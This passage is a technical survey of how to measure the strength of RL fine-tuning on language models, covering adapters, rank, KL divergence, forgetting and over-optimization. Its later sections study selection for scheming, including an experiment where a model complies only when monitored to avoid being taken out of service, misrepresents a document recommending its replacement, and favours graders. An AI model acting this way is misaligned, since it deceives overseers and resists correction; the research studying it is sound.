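The left side is the information that the update carries about the reward function, and the right side is the entropy of the advantage, which measures how unpredictable the advantage is. The entropy of a pass/fail result is highest, at 1 bit, when the model succeeds half the time. It falls to 0.47 bits at a 90% success rate and 0.08 bits at 99%.

In their experiment on the MATH dataset, they trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 answers to each, which gives at most

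$$10{,}000 \times 32 \times 1 = 320{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

The rank-1 adapter had about 3 million parameters. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold roughly 6 million bits, nearly 19 times the most information the rewards could supply.

SFT can supply much more information, because every token in an example carries some. Language models typically have a loss of about 1 bit per token, so 10,000 written solutions of 1,000 tokens each would contain about 10 million bits, more than the rank-1 adapter could hold.

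### Objections to the information argument

Both figures are upper limits, and the real requirements may be far lower. Morris and colleagues' run on GSM8K used 7,500 problems, with four answers to each and three passes, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. Thirteen BF16 parameters store only 208 bits. The information argument explains why 3 million parameters were enough, but not why 13 worked so well. The SFT figure is for memorizing every example, and learning the general skill may take much less.

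The 1-bit limit also applies only to a single pass/fail result. Partial credit could supply more than 1 bit, and Thinking Machines note that a model might learn much more from each attempt under other kinds of RL, such as training it to predict its environment.

The comparison with SFT may also reflect where the answers come from. In the SFT runs, the model learned from solutions it had not written, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on its own outputs might give different results. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) tested a similar setup in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a teacher model with RL, then had a student model with a TinyLoRA adapter write its own answers while the teacher provided a training signal for every token. On mathematics, the student earned about 10% more reward than a model with the same kind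 of adapter trained directly with RL. If tiny adapters do poorly in SFT because they receive too much information, this richer signal should have made the results worse. Training on the model's own answers may therefore matter more than the sparseness of the reward.

The amount of information in the rewards also doesn't measure selection pressure. Rewards assigned by coin toss would have the full 1 bit of entropy per answer without selecting for anything, and a single bit can be enough to choose between two policies that behave very differently.

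### Ord's estimate

Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that a model can learn about 3 bits from each token during most of pretraining. In RL on long reasoning problems, it may write more than 10,000 tokens before receiving a single pass/fail result, so it can learn less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a million tokens, the figure is below 0.000001.

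Ord checks the figure of 3 bits per token by dividing the storage in GPT-4's weights by the number of tokens in its training data. He assumes about a trillion parameters of about 30 bits each, and 10 trillion tokens. If each parameter holds 2 bits instead, the result is 0.2 bits per token. Pretraining would still supply at least 2,000 times as much information per token as RL on long problems.

Ord cautions that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some information is more valuable than other information. He suggests that RL's low information rate may limit how broadly models learn rather than how good they become at the tasks they train on. If so, a run that supplied very little information could still greatly change a model's behaviour on those tasks.

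### Generalization bounds from tiny adapters

Tiny adapters also make it possible to prove that a model's performance will carry over to new problems. The proof uses the fact that a short description leaves little room to memorize the training set. If it takes $C$ bits to describe an update, Zhu, Alur and Kang show that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal{R} \ge \hat{\mathcal{R}} - \Big(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

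Here $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ is the accuracy on $m$ training problems with $n$ sampled answers to each, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the expected accuracy on new problems of the same kind.

For example, with 10,000 problems, many answers to each and a $\delta$ of 5%, an update of 208 bits lowers the guaranteed accuracy by about 9 percentage points. A rank-1 adapter with 3 million 16-bit parameters takes 48 million bits to describe without compression, which raises the subtracted term to about 41. Accuracy is at most 1, so the guaranteed accuracy is below zero and the guarantee is uninformative.

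Zhu, Alur and Kang obtained useful accuracy guarantees for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracies were within 6% to 11% of the models' scores and exceeded the accuracy of the untrained models by 9% to 51%. The tiny adapters kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy.

But these guarantees don't limit how much a developer trained the model. The formula uses only the description length of the final update, so a developer can train a teacher with any number of parameters and any amount of RL, then transfer what it learned to a small adapter. A cap on the number of trained parameters would not account for the teacher's optimization unless it covered the teacher too. The guarantees also apply only to the reward on problems like those in training, so a model could meet them and still behave badly elsewhere.

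### Neither kind of rank tracks pressure

An update can have a higher rank than it needs. An unrestricted RL run can produce an update of rank 4,096 when rank 1 would have worked equally well, because training does not remove the unnecessary patterns.

The exact rank of an update is almost useless as a measure of pressure. It can reach its maximum early in a run, after which it can't increase with further training, and random rewards would also produce full rank.

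Stable rank can fall as the reward's effect on the model grows. In the example with $3a$ of noise, suppose that training runs for four times as many steps and the reward keeps pushing in the same direction. The useful pattern grows fourfold while the noise only doubles, so the stable rank falls from about 10 to about 3.

The smallest sufficient rank depends on the task and the pretrained model, not on how long a particular run lasted. A developer can find it only by training again with different rank limits. A low value may mean that the model was already close to being able to do the task.

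The strength of the leading pattern is a more promising measure. Cai and colleagues found that the pattern changed almost linearly during RL, and they could extrapolate it from an early part of the run. Qwen3-8B-Base had an average score of 46.3 after 40% of training, and extrapolation raised it to 53.3, compared with 53.4 for the fully trained model. But this strength is a kind of displacement, so it also depends on which weights are used to compute a given function.

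### Why few parameters can change behaviour a great deal

Limiting the number of trained parameters doesn't limit how large their values can become. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and a developer trains one number that is added to the score for "yes". Raising it from 0 to 5 makes the model answer "yes" 99.3% of the time, with a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats. Raising it further increases the divergence without limit.

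One trained number can also change every weight in a model. In TinyLoRA, the number multiplies a fixed pattern that covers a whole matrix, and several matrices can share the same number. Training thirteen parameters this way raised accuracy on the AMC problems from 30.0% to 54.5%. Other researchers have produced broad misbehaviour with rank-1 adapters.

There is some evidence that a lower rank limits changes in the policy in practice. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, ran short GRPO experiments on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and found that KL divergence from the starting model rose with the adapter's rank. They also prove an upper limit on the divergence for a network with one layer. The limit increases with the factor

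$$(2\sqrt{r} + \sqrt{d} + \sqrt{k})^2$$

where $d$ and $k$ are the dimensions of the weight matrix. If both are 2,048, raising the rank from 1 to 64 increases this factor by only about a third. The learning rate and the number of steps also raise the limit, so a low rank by itself guarantees little. Rottman and colleagues add that in a deep network, later layers can amplify a low-rank change made in an early one.

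## How well the measures predict what training did to the model

A short distance or a low rank matters to a developer only if it correlates with some effect on the model. Researchers have most often compared these measures with forgetting, the loss of old skills while a model learns a new task. In the most direct comparison, by Shenfeld and colleagues, KL divergence predicted forgetting much better than the weight measures did, but later results for language models are weaker and partly contradictory.

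### The ParityMNIST experiment

RL on a large model takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues ran most of their tests on the small network that sorts handwritten digits into even and odd, a task they call ParityMNIST. They pretrained the network on 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing, with an extra input marking which task each image belonged to. Then they fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured forgetting as the resulting fall in accuracy on clothing.

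They compared five ways of fine-tuning:

- GRPO, rewarding any label of the correct parity
- GRPO with a KL penalty
- SFT with every even digit labelled 0 and every odd digit labelled 1
- SFT with even digits labelled 0 or 4 at random, and odd digits 1 or 5
- SFT with "oracle" labels, chosen to keep the network as close as possible to its starting policy

For each method, they tried 15 learning rates between $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and $10^{-3}$, two learning rate schedules, and one or two passes through the data. Including intermediate checkpoints, this gave about 500 models per method. They then fitted a quadratic curve predicting forgetting from each candidate measure. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that each curve accounts for.

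| Measure | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \Vert \pi_T)$ | 0.96 |
| KL divergence with the policies swapped | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Change in internal activations, L2 | 0.55 |
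| Change in internal activations, L1 | 0.52 |
| Update sparsity | not usable |
| Update rank | not usable |

All these figures are for ParityMNIST, and the paper has no such table for language models. The table gives no score for sparsity or rank, probably because they hardly varied. Every method produced full-rank updates, and the sparsity disappeared in 32-bit training. The table also leaves out ordinary Frobenius displacement, path length, step count and summed learning rate, so it doesn't show how well they predict.

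Fisher-weighted distance predicted forgetting far less well than the KL divergence on the new task did. This is surprising because the researchers computed the Fisher information on the old task, the one the network was forgetting, and for small changes the distance should track the KL divergence on that task. One likely reason for the poor prediction is that many of the changes were not small, since the highest learning rate was more than 300 times the lowest.

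A measure with a low $R^2$ may still be useful for comparing runs of a single method. If RL and SFT each follow a tight curve but the two curves lie apart, a single curve fitted to both will have a low $R^2$. Shenfeld and colleagues report that this happened with the activation distances. The same might be true of displacement, in which case it could still rank a series of SFT runs correctly.

### The oracle labels

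The oracle labels are used to test whether a smaller KL divergence leads to less forgetting. Suppose the network is given an image of a 4 and assigns 30% probability to the label 4, 20% to the label 6, and 50% to odd labels. The oracle drops the odd labels and keeps the proportions of the rest, so it labels the image 4 in 60% of cases and 6 in 40%. The first SFT scheme would label it 0, to which the network gave a very low probability.

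The network trained on oracle labels forgot less than the one trained with RL. In another test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. These results are good evidence that the policy a run arrives at matters more than the algorithm that produced it.

However, the test does not fully separate KL divergence from weight change, because labels close to the network's own predictions probably also require smaller changes to the weights. The paper doesn't report how far the oracle runs moved the weights.

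Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, policy gradient training converges to the successful policy with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_0)$. But *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) points out that researchers often measure forgetting against the divergence in the opposite direction. The direction hardly matters on ParityMNIST, because both fit well.

### Weaker results in language models

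Shenfeld and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. A quadratic fit of forgetting against KL divergence had an $R^2$ of 0.71. They attribute the extra scatter to noise in estimating the divergence and the accuracies.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a looser relationship between KL divergence and forgetting. The correlation was 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation. They trained Llama and Qwen models on three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on the other tasks, which included two safety datasets.

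The table gives their results for the two smaller models. "Own answers" means SFT on correct answers sampled from the model before training, and "outside answers" means SFT on answers from a larger Llama model. Drops are in percentage points.

| Model and new task | Own answers: KL | Drop | Outside answers: KL | Drop | GRPO: KL | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
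| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1,254.7 | 24.2 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

These 18 results reproduce the correlation of 0.52, which is dominated by a few very large values from Countdown. Correlating the ranks instead of the values, which doesn't assume a straight-line relationship, gives only a slightly higher figure of 0.54.

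In every row, GRPO had both the smallest divergence and the smallest drop. Divergence is much worse at predicting which of the two kinds of SFT forgets more. In four of the six rows, the SFT run with the larger divergence forgot less.

KL divergence is an even less reliable guide when comparing different tasks. GRPO on Countdown produced a divergence of 70.6 in the Llama model with no loss of other skills, while the Qwen model lost 14 points after SFT on its own answers to MMLU, with a divergence of only 3.0. Answer length may be part of the reason, because a divergence summed over a whole answer tends to grow with the number of tokens. A developer could not safely apply a KL limit chosen on one task to another.

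The same experiments suggest that measures of effort predict forgetting poorly. Chen and colleagues list the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes for SFT and RL, so the step counts and summed learning rates should have been roughly similar. Yet after training on IFEval, the Llama model lost 26.2 points with SFT on outside answers and 1.6 with GRPO. The lower learning rates that developers often choose for RL therefore can't be the only reason it causes less forgetting.

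Other papers now assume the link. *GFT* (2026) reports that SFT moved a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model farther in KL divergence than GRPO did and caused more forgetting. It uses the divergence as a proxy for forgetting but doesn't test whether the divergence predicts forgetting.

### Old prompts and new prompts

Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL divergence on prompts from the new task, which a developer always has. Forgetting happens on old tasks, and the mathematical guarantees apply only there. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that, for scores between 0 and 1, becomes

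$$|\text{change in average score on the old task}| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{old}}}$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{old}}$ is the divergence over whole answers to the old task's prompts. (*TMS* (2026) proves a similar bound that is twice as loose.) A divergence of 0.02 nats limits the change in score to 0.1. At 2 nats the limit reaches 1, which rules nothing out.

Luo and colleagues argue that the divergence on new prompts can replace the divergence on old ones only if the two tasks are similar. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model on five kinds of problem in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. With GRPO, an RL method, average accuracy fell from 59.3%, measured on each task right after training on it, to 48.5%, measured on all five at the end. With SFT, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. The drop with RL was about half as large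 as with SFT, but still substantial.

They also found that a KL penalty on the current task's prompts didn't reliably improve final accuracy across model sizes. Chen and colleagues found that removing the penalty made little difference except for Llama models trained on IFEval, and *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that removing it also made little difference in image classification. These results are consistent with those of Shenfeld and colleagues, whose main RL runs stayed close to the starting policy without a penalty.

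Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a more awkward result in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with either RL or SFT and measured the divergence on prompts from the old tasks, which should be the better choice. The RL model had the larger divergence but kept more of its old abilities. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads identified as important in the original model, compared with 52% for the SFT model.

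This result comes from one small model, and the comparison isn't like for like, because RL started from the model that had already gone through SFT. But the theory allows the result. The bound limits how far a score can fall at a given divergence, and a model can change the wording of every answer without getting any more of them wrong.

### Distance and location

Displacement was a better predictor in a small study of image models. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions, on satellite images and on pet photographs. Xia varied the learning rate and used both full fine-tuning and LoRA, then measured what share of its original accuracy each model kept on a standard set of everyday images.

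Across 48 runs, the rank correlation between relative weight change and retained accuracy was −0.84. The similarity between the old and new models' internal representations had a correlation of 0.96 with retained accuracy, but this difference in strength could be due to chance because the runs covered only 16 distinct configurations. A strong correlation is not surprising, since much of the variation came from the learning rate, which affects both how far the weights move and how much the model forgets.

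When runs trained different parts of the model, weight displacement did not predict how much of its original accuracy the model kept. Training only the last block of layers at a high learning rate moved the weights farther than training the whole model at a lower one, but the model kept 83.8% of its original accuracy, compared with 22.3% when the whole model was trained.

Step counts could not distinguish the runs in this study, because every run on the satellite images was 300 steps long. The summed learning rate ranked the full fine-tuning runs correctly. Their retained share fell from 55.0% at the lowest rate to 3.7% at the highest, but LoRA retained 86.4% at that same highest rate.

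Luo and colleagues have evidence that knowing which weights moved is useful even when knowing the total amount of movement is not. After each of the five tasks, they recorded which weights had moved most and penalized further movement of those weights during later tasks. The model finished with an average accuracy of 67.3%, compared with 56.2% when they protected the same number of randomly chosen weights, which was about the same as no protection. Accuracy was 57.4% when they penalized squared changes instead of absolute ones, so the form of the penalty mattered almost as much as the choice of weights.

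They explain this by arguing that RL tends to move a weight farther if the old policy is more sensitive to it. Their derivation assumes that updates are proportional to the gradient, but Adam's are not, so the experiment supports the method better than the theorem does.

### Reward over-optimization

Forgetting is a side effect of training. Strong optimization more directly causes over-optimization, where the reward keeps rising while the thing it was meant to represent gets worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) plots this effect against KL divergence.

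They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models to imitate its scores. Then they optimized language models against the proxies, either with RL or with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Writing $d$ for the square root of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_0)$, they found that the gain in gold score followed

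$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted separately for each method. In both cases the gold score rises at first and later falls. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25 in the first formula, the score would peak at a divergence of 4 nats and be back at its starting value by 16.

Best-of-$n$ sampling produces a KL divergence of about $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so 4 nats corresponds to choosing the best of roughly 150 answers. RL produced far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues warned against using the divergence to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

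For example, suppose a reward depends only on whether a model answers "yes", and training raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 90%. A second run does the same but also raises the probability that the model opens with "Hello" rather than "Hi" from 50% to 90%. If the two choices are independent, the second run has twice the divergence but the same reward.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found a similar rise and fall with DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model. It sometimes occurred before training had finished one pass through the data. Within a single method and task, then, KL divergence is a reasonable guide to how close a run is to over-optimization, but finding the peak still requires a better measure of quality.

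### Small updates with broad effects

Some of the worst changes in behaviour have come from training that looks minor by most of the measures. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful examples starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it with bad medical advice, among other data, and found that a single rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough.

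This update has the lowest rank an update can have, though the distance it moves the weights may not be small. KL divergence on the training prompts would also have given little warning, because it would show that the model's medical advice had changed, as intended, but not that its answers to other questions had changed too.

Loss of safety training is a similar case. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal behaviour by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples. One pass through that data takes at most ten steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less. This is why Chen and colleagues included safety datasets in their measure of forgetting.

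Skills added late in training may be especially easy to lose. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) fine-tuned four models on new documents. One Qwen model lost nearly 15 points in following instructions and more than 25 in mathematics, while skills that came mainly from pretraining hardly changed. Across tasks, how much a model had improved between pretraining and release correlated at about 0.9 with how much it lost after fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning pushes a model back toward its pretrained behaviour. They did not test refusals, but if refusals follow the same pattern, a model could become less likely to refuse harmful requests while its score on a general-knowledge benchmark stayed the same.

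The amount of earlier safety training may matter too. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) varied how far safety training could move a model from its reference policy. Up to a threshold, models that had moved farther in KL divergence had higher safety rewards after later fine-tuning on something else. Capping KL divergence at every stage of training could therefore make safety behaviour more fragile.

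### What forgetting can stand in for

Forgetting, measured on a broad set of old benchmarks, shows fairly directly whether a run harmed skills it wasn't meant to change. KL divergence roughly predicts forgetting when the runs being compared share a model and a task. A lower benchmark score doesn't always mean that an ability is gone, however. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little retraining brought forgotten abilities back, and Shenfeld and colleagues note that some losses may be due to a mismatch in answer format.

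Forgetting is a poor measure of how strongly a run pushed the model toward its reward. With GRPO on Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 60.4 points on the puzzle and lost nothing on average elsewhere. With SFT on outside answers, it gained 25.5 points on the puzzle and lost an average of 36.4 elsewhere. Judging by forgetting alone would suggest that GRPO had barely affected the model, though it raised the Countdown score by more than twice as much as SFT did.

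Forgetting benchmarks test whether a model has kept its old skills. They don't test for new habits, such as exploiting errors in a grader, which a model can pick up without losing any of those skills. The strong correlation on ParityMNIST is therefore no reason to expect KL divergence on the training task to predict a change in a model's goals.

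## What the measures say about selection for scheming

In the argument that RL might produce a schemer, scheming competes with other ways of earning reward. The outcome depends on how likely the starting model is to scheme, how much more reward scheming earns than the alternatives, and how long that difference compounds during training. Displacement, sparsity and rank don't directly measure any of these factors, and a step count is relevant only to the last. The outcome can be calculated exactly for one idealized kind of RL.

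### How reward shifts the odds

With a KL penalty, RL on a single prompt maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. The second sum is the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, the derivative for every answer is zero:

$$r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \beta - \lambda = 0$$

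The constant $\lambda$ comes from requiring the probabilities to sum to 1. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the same for every answer, so it cancels when we compare two answers:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose $A$ is a scheming answer, $B$ is an honest one, and the odds of $A$ against $B$ start at 1 to 10,000. If $A$ earns 0.05 more reward than $B$ and $\beta$ is 0.01, training multiplies the odds by $e^5$, or about 148, raising them to about 1.5 to 100. If $\beta$ is 0.005, the multiplier is about 22,000, and the scheming answer becomes about twice as likely as the honest one.

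The formula includes no property of the weights, so two models could reach the same odds with very different displacement, sparsity and rank. The policy would also change very little by most standards. If $A$ and $B$ are the only possible answers, the rise to 1.5 in 100 produces a divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_0)$ of about 0.06 nats. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \Vert \pi)$, which best predicted forgetting on ParityMNIST, is only 0.014 nats.

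### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula assumes that training has converged and that the network can represent the best policy, which requires adjusting the probability of each answer to each prompt independently. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one prompt changes its behaviour on others.

Real training also has to sample a behaviour before reinforcing it. In a run of 20 steps with 128 answers each, a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per answer has a 77% chance of never appearing, unless training on other answers makes it more common.

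A higher average reward may not be enough either. Suppose that scheming answers pass a test 95% of the time and honest ones 90%, again an average difference of 0.05. With pass/fail rewards and a $\beta$ of 0.01, training moves nearly all the probability to passing answers of both kinds, so the odds of scheming rise by only about 6% (0.95/0.90). The multiplier of 148 applies only if no honest answer can earn as much reward as the scheming ones, for example because the grader marks every honest answer down slightly.

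### The effect of the starting policy

Geodesic, an AI safety research group, built toy models of RL before convergence and without a KL penalty. The policy chooses among three actions, each with an adjustable score, and each step changes an action's score in proportion to

$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. Because of the factor $\pi_i$, common actions get a bigger push than rare ones that earn the same reward. For example, suppose two actions earn a reward of 1 and a third earns nothing, and their probabilities are 20%, 10% and 70%. With a learning rate of 1, the first action's score rises by 0.14 and the second's by 0.07. The first action was twice as likely as the second and is now 2.15 times as likely, and the gap keeps growing. Under the KL-penalty formula, the ratio would have stayed at 2.

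Geodesic also considered a model that can solve 80% of its tasks faithfully but can earn full reward on all of them by cheating. If cheating starts out rare, the model learns to work faithfully first and turns to cheating later. The update rule implies that the delay depends heavily on the starting probability of cheating. A model that starts out cheating 1% of the time and otherwise works faithfully takes about 270 steps to reach 50%, while one that starts at 0.01% takes about 25,000.

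A cap on steps would be useful in this toy model, but a safe cap would depend on how often the starting model cheats, which isn't in the training log. Chance also affects whether a run learns to cheat. When Geodesic used small batches of sampled actions, some runs from apparently safe starting points happened to sample cheating early and then learned it.

In the last of Geodesic's examples, which is the closest to scheming, an aligned and a misaligned pattern of reasoning lead to the same actions in training but different actions elsewhere. Runs that started with different mixtures of the two had identical training curves, but only those that started with mostly aligned reasoning behaved well outside training. KL divergence between the actions on training tasks would also have been identical. Geodesic presents these models as aids to intuition, not as proof that language models behave this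 way.

### The number of environments

*Physics of RL* also considers how diverse the training tasks are. Its toy model sorts answers by whether they involve reasoning about reward, and gives each kind of reasoning its own skill level, which rises with use. In a single environment, reward-seeking can become dominant if it is more successful from the start or improves fast enough to catch up.

Practice in one environment also improves performance in others. If reward-seeking has an advantage on average and carries over to other environments at least as well as task-specific skills, adding environments eventually makes it dominant. The lower the starting probability of reward-seeking, the more environments this takes, roughly following a power law. A low starting probability therefore doesn't guarantee safety if the developer keeps adding environments.

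The model assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a reward-seeker do the same task, an assumption its author calls probably unrealistic. A commenter also objects that reasoning about reward takes extra work. If a reward-seeker still needs all the ordinary skills to complete each task, training might improve those skills and never add the reasoning about reward.

### Can a small update produce a schemer?

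Measures of weight change would be more relevant if the starting model lacked abilities that scheming requires. A schemer has to understand its training, plan beyond the current task and act on the plan. If RL had to build these abilities from scratch, a small update might be too small to encode them. The 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues trained hold 208 bits, which is very little space for a new planning algorithm.

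Carlsmith describes a different obstacle, which is that gradient descent makes tiny changes and each one has to improve the reward. Suppose a model wants to collect gold coins during the current episode (roughly, one training task), and would scheme if it wanted them over all time. Extending its horizon slightly might not lead to any scheming, so it might earn no extra reward, and training would not favor extending it further. Carlsmith compares this to a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family. Probably no tiny change to his synapses would make him care about the distant future.

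He considers this a fairly strong but not decisive objection to the idea that training would turn an honest model into a schemer. Gradient descent works in spaces with billions of dimensions, where there may be gradual routes that nobody would have guessed.

A model that can already plan and knows about training may need much less change to become a schemer. If its goals are separate from the abilities it uses to pursue them, training could redirect those abilities by changing only the goals. Carlsmith doubts that human minds are organized so neatly, and a model whose goals, habits and skills are tangled together might need broader changes. Many different goals would motivate scheming, so one of them may be close to what the model already wants. But earlier training should also have left the model close to the intended goal, so it isn't clear whether that goal or a scheming one is easier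 to reach.

Carlsmith uses the "nearest" goal to mean the one that gradient descent would reach most easily, which isn't necessarily the one closest in weight space. A model is much more sensitive to weight changes in some directions than in others, so a small displacement could redirect its planning while a large one had almost no effect.

### An experiment with a few steps of RL

Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, tested how RL affects a model that already has some of the ingredients of scheming. They used synthetic documents and SFT to give Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, four traits: it aims to help as many people as possible over time, treats rules as means to an end, weighs risks by their probability, and knows how oversight works. None of the training examples showed the model acting differently when watched.

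They then trained it with RL in three environments, each with a company policy that conflicted with helping the user. A sales agent had to recommend the Pro plan to customers who needed only the free one. A coding agent had to skip type checks for users on the free tier, and an assistant had to pass questions on sensitive topics to a weaker model. The agent could read a file that showed whether anyone was monitoring the session. Every session during RL was monitored, so an agent that followed the policy only when watched would earn the same reward as one that always followed it.

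The "oversight flip" is the compliance rate in monitored sessions minus the rate in unmonitored ones. The researchers chose a checkpoint from each run using a stopping rule based only on monitored compliance, but continued training to 20 steps. The last two columns below are averages over four runs, calculated from tests during training. They differ slightly from the paper's headline results.

| Environment | Flip before RL | Flip at the chosen checkpoint | Flip at step 18 |
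|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Type checks | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Sensitive questions | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.10 |

This was very light training by the usual measures of effort. The chosen checkpoints came after 4 to 14 steps, and the learning rates over all 20 steps sum to $4 \times 10^{-4}$. That is a third of the sum for the 400-step GRPO run by Miahi and Belilovsky, and adjusting for the higher rates that LoRA needs would make the fraction smaller still. Every stage, including the one that implanted the traits, trained only a rank-8 adapter. Repeating the sales experiment with ranks 16 and 32 made no noticeable difference.

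The starting policy mattered much more. A control model that had learned about oversight but lacked the other traits received the same RL, and it showed no oversight flip in two environments and flips of 0.06 to 0.39 in sales. Before RL, the control usually complied because the rules required it, while the model with the traits usually complied because it expected that getting caught would take it out of service and stop it from helping future users. RL seems to have amplified each model's existing reasons for complying, much as in Geodesic's toy model.

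More gradient steps didn't always make the problem worse. On sensitive questions, the flip shrank as the model started to follow the policy in unmonitored sessions too, so capping training at eight steps would have left a larger flip.

The comparison with the control isn't entirely fair, because the control received far less fine-tuning before RL. The researchers also chose the wording of users' requests partly to maximize scheming-like reasoning before RL, and they haven't yet checked the AI classifiers' labels for this reasoning against human judgments. The effect also didn't extend to every kind of scheming. In a separate test, when the model had to summarize a spreadsheet that recommended replacing it, it misrepresented the recommendation 13% of the time before RL and 4.5% to 11% of the time afterwards.

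By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had more than 10,000 steps of RL, and *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* reports no trace of scheming in it in ordinary training. The two results come from different kinds of test, but if we judged by step count, we would worry more about R1-Zero.

### Evaluation awareness along RL runs

Larger runs provide evidence about habits that scheming would require, such as reasoning about tests and graders. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task is graded or overseen as capabilities-focused RL continued. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games, but successful cheating didn't rise with it. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical response, quotes OpenAI's statement that observed reward hacking stayed very low over the same part of training.

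Højmark and colleagues gave checkpoints from the o3 run conflicting beliefs about which coding style the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and EU law preferred, then averaged the results over 14 coding evaluations. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader, while choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little. RL therefore made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, not just to stated preferences in general. The effect also depends on what the training rewards. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour toward the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

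Total training poorly predicts either habit when the kind of training changes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarizes work by Bharadwaj and Kirk on OLMo-3, a model with publicly available checkpoints. The model's stated awareness of being tested was negligible during pretraining, rose with SFT, fell with DPO and rose again with RLVR. In related work, extending only the RLVR stage roughly doubled it. A comment on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* points out that the released o3 scored lower than two earlier checkpoints from its RL run, despite having more total training, probably because safety training came in between.

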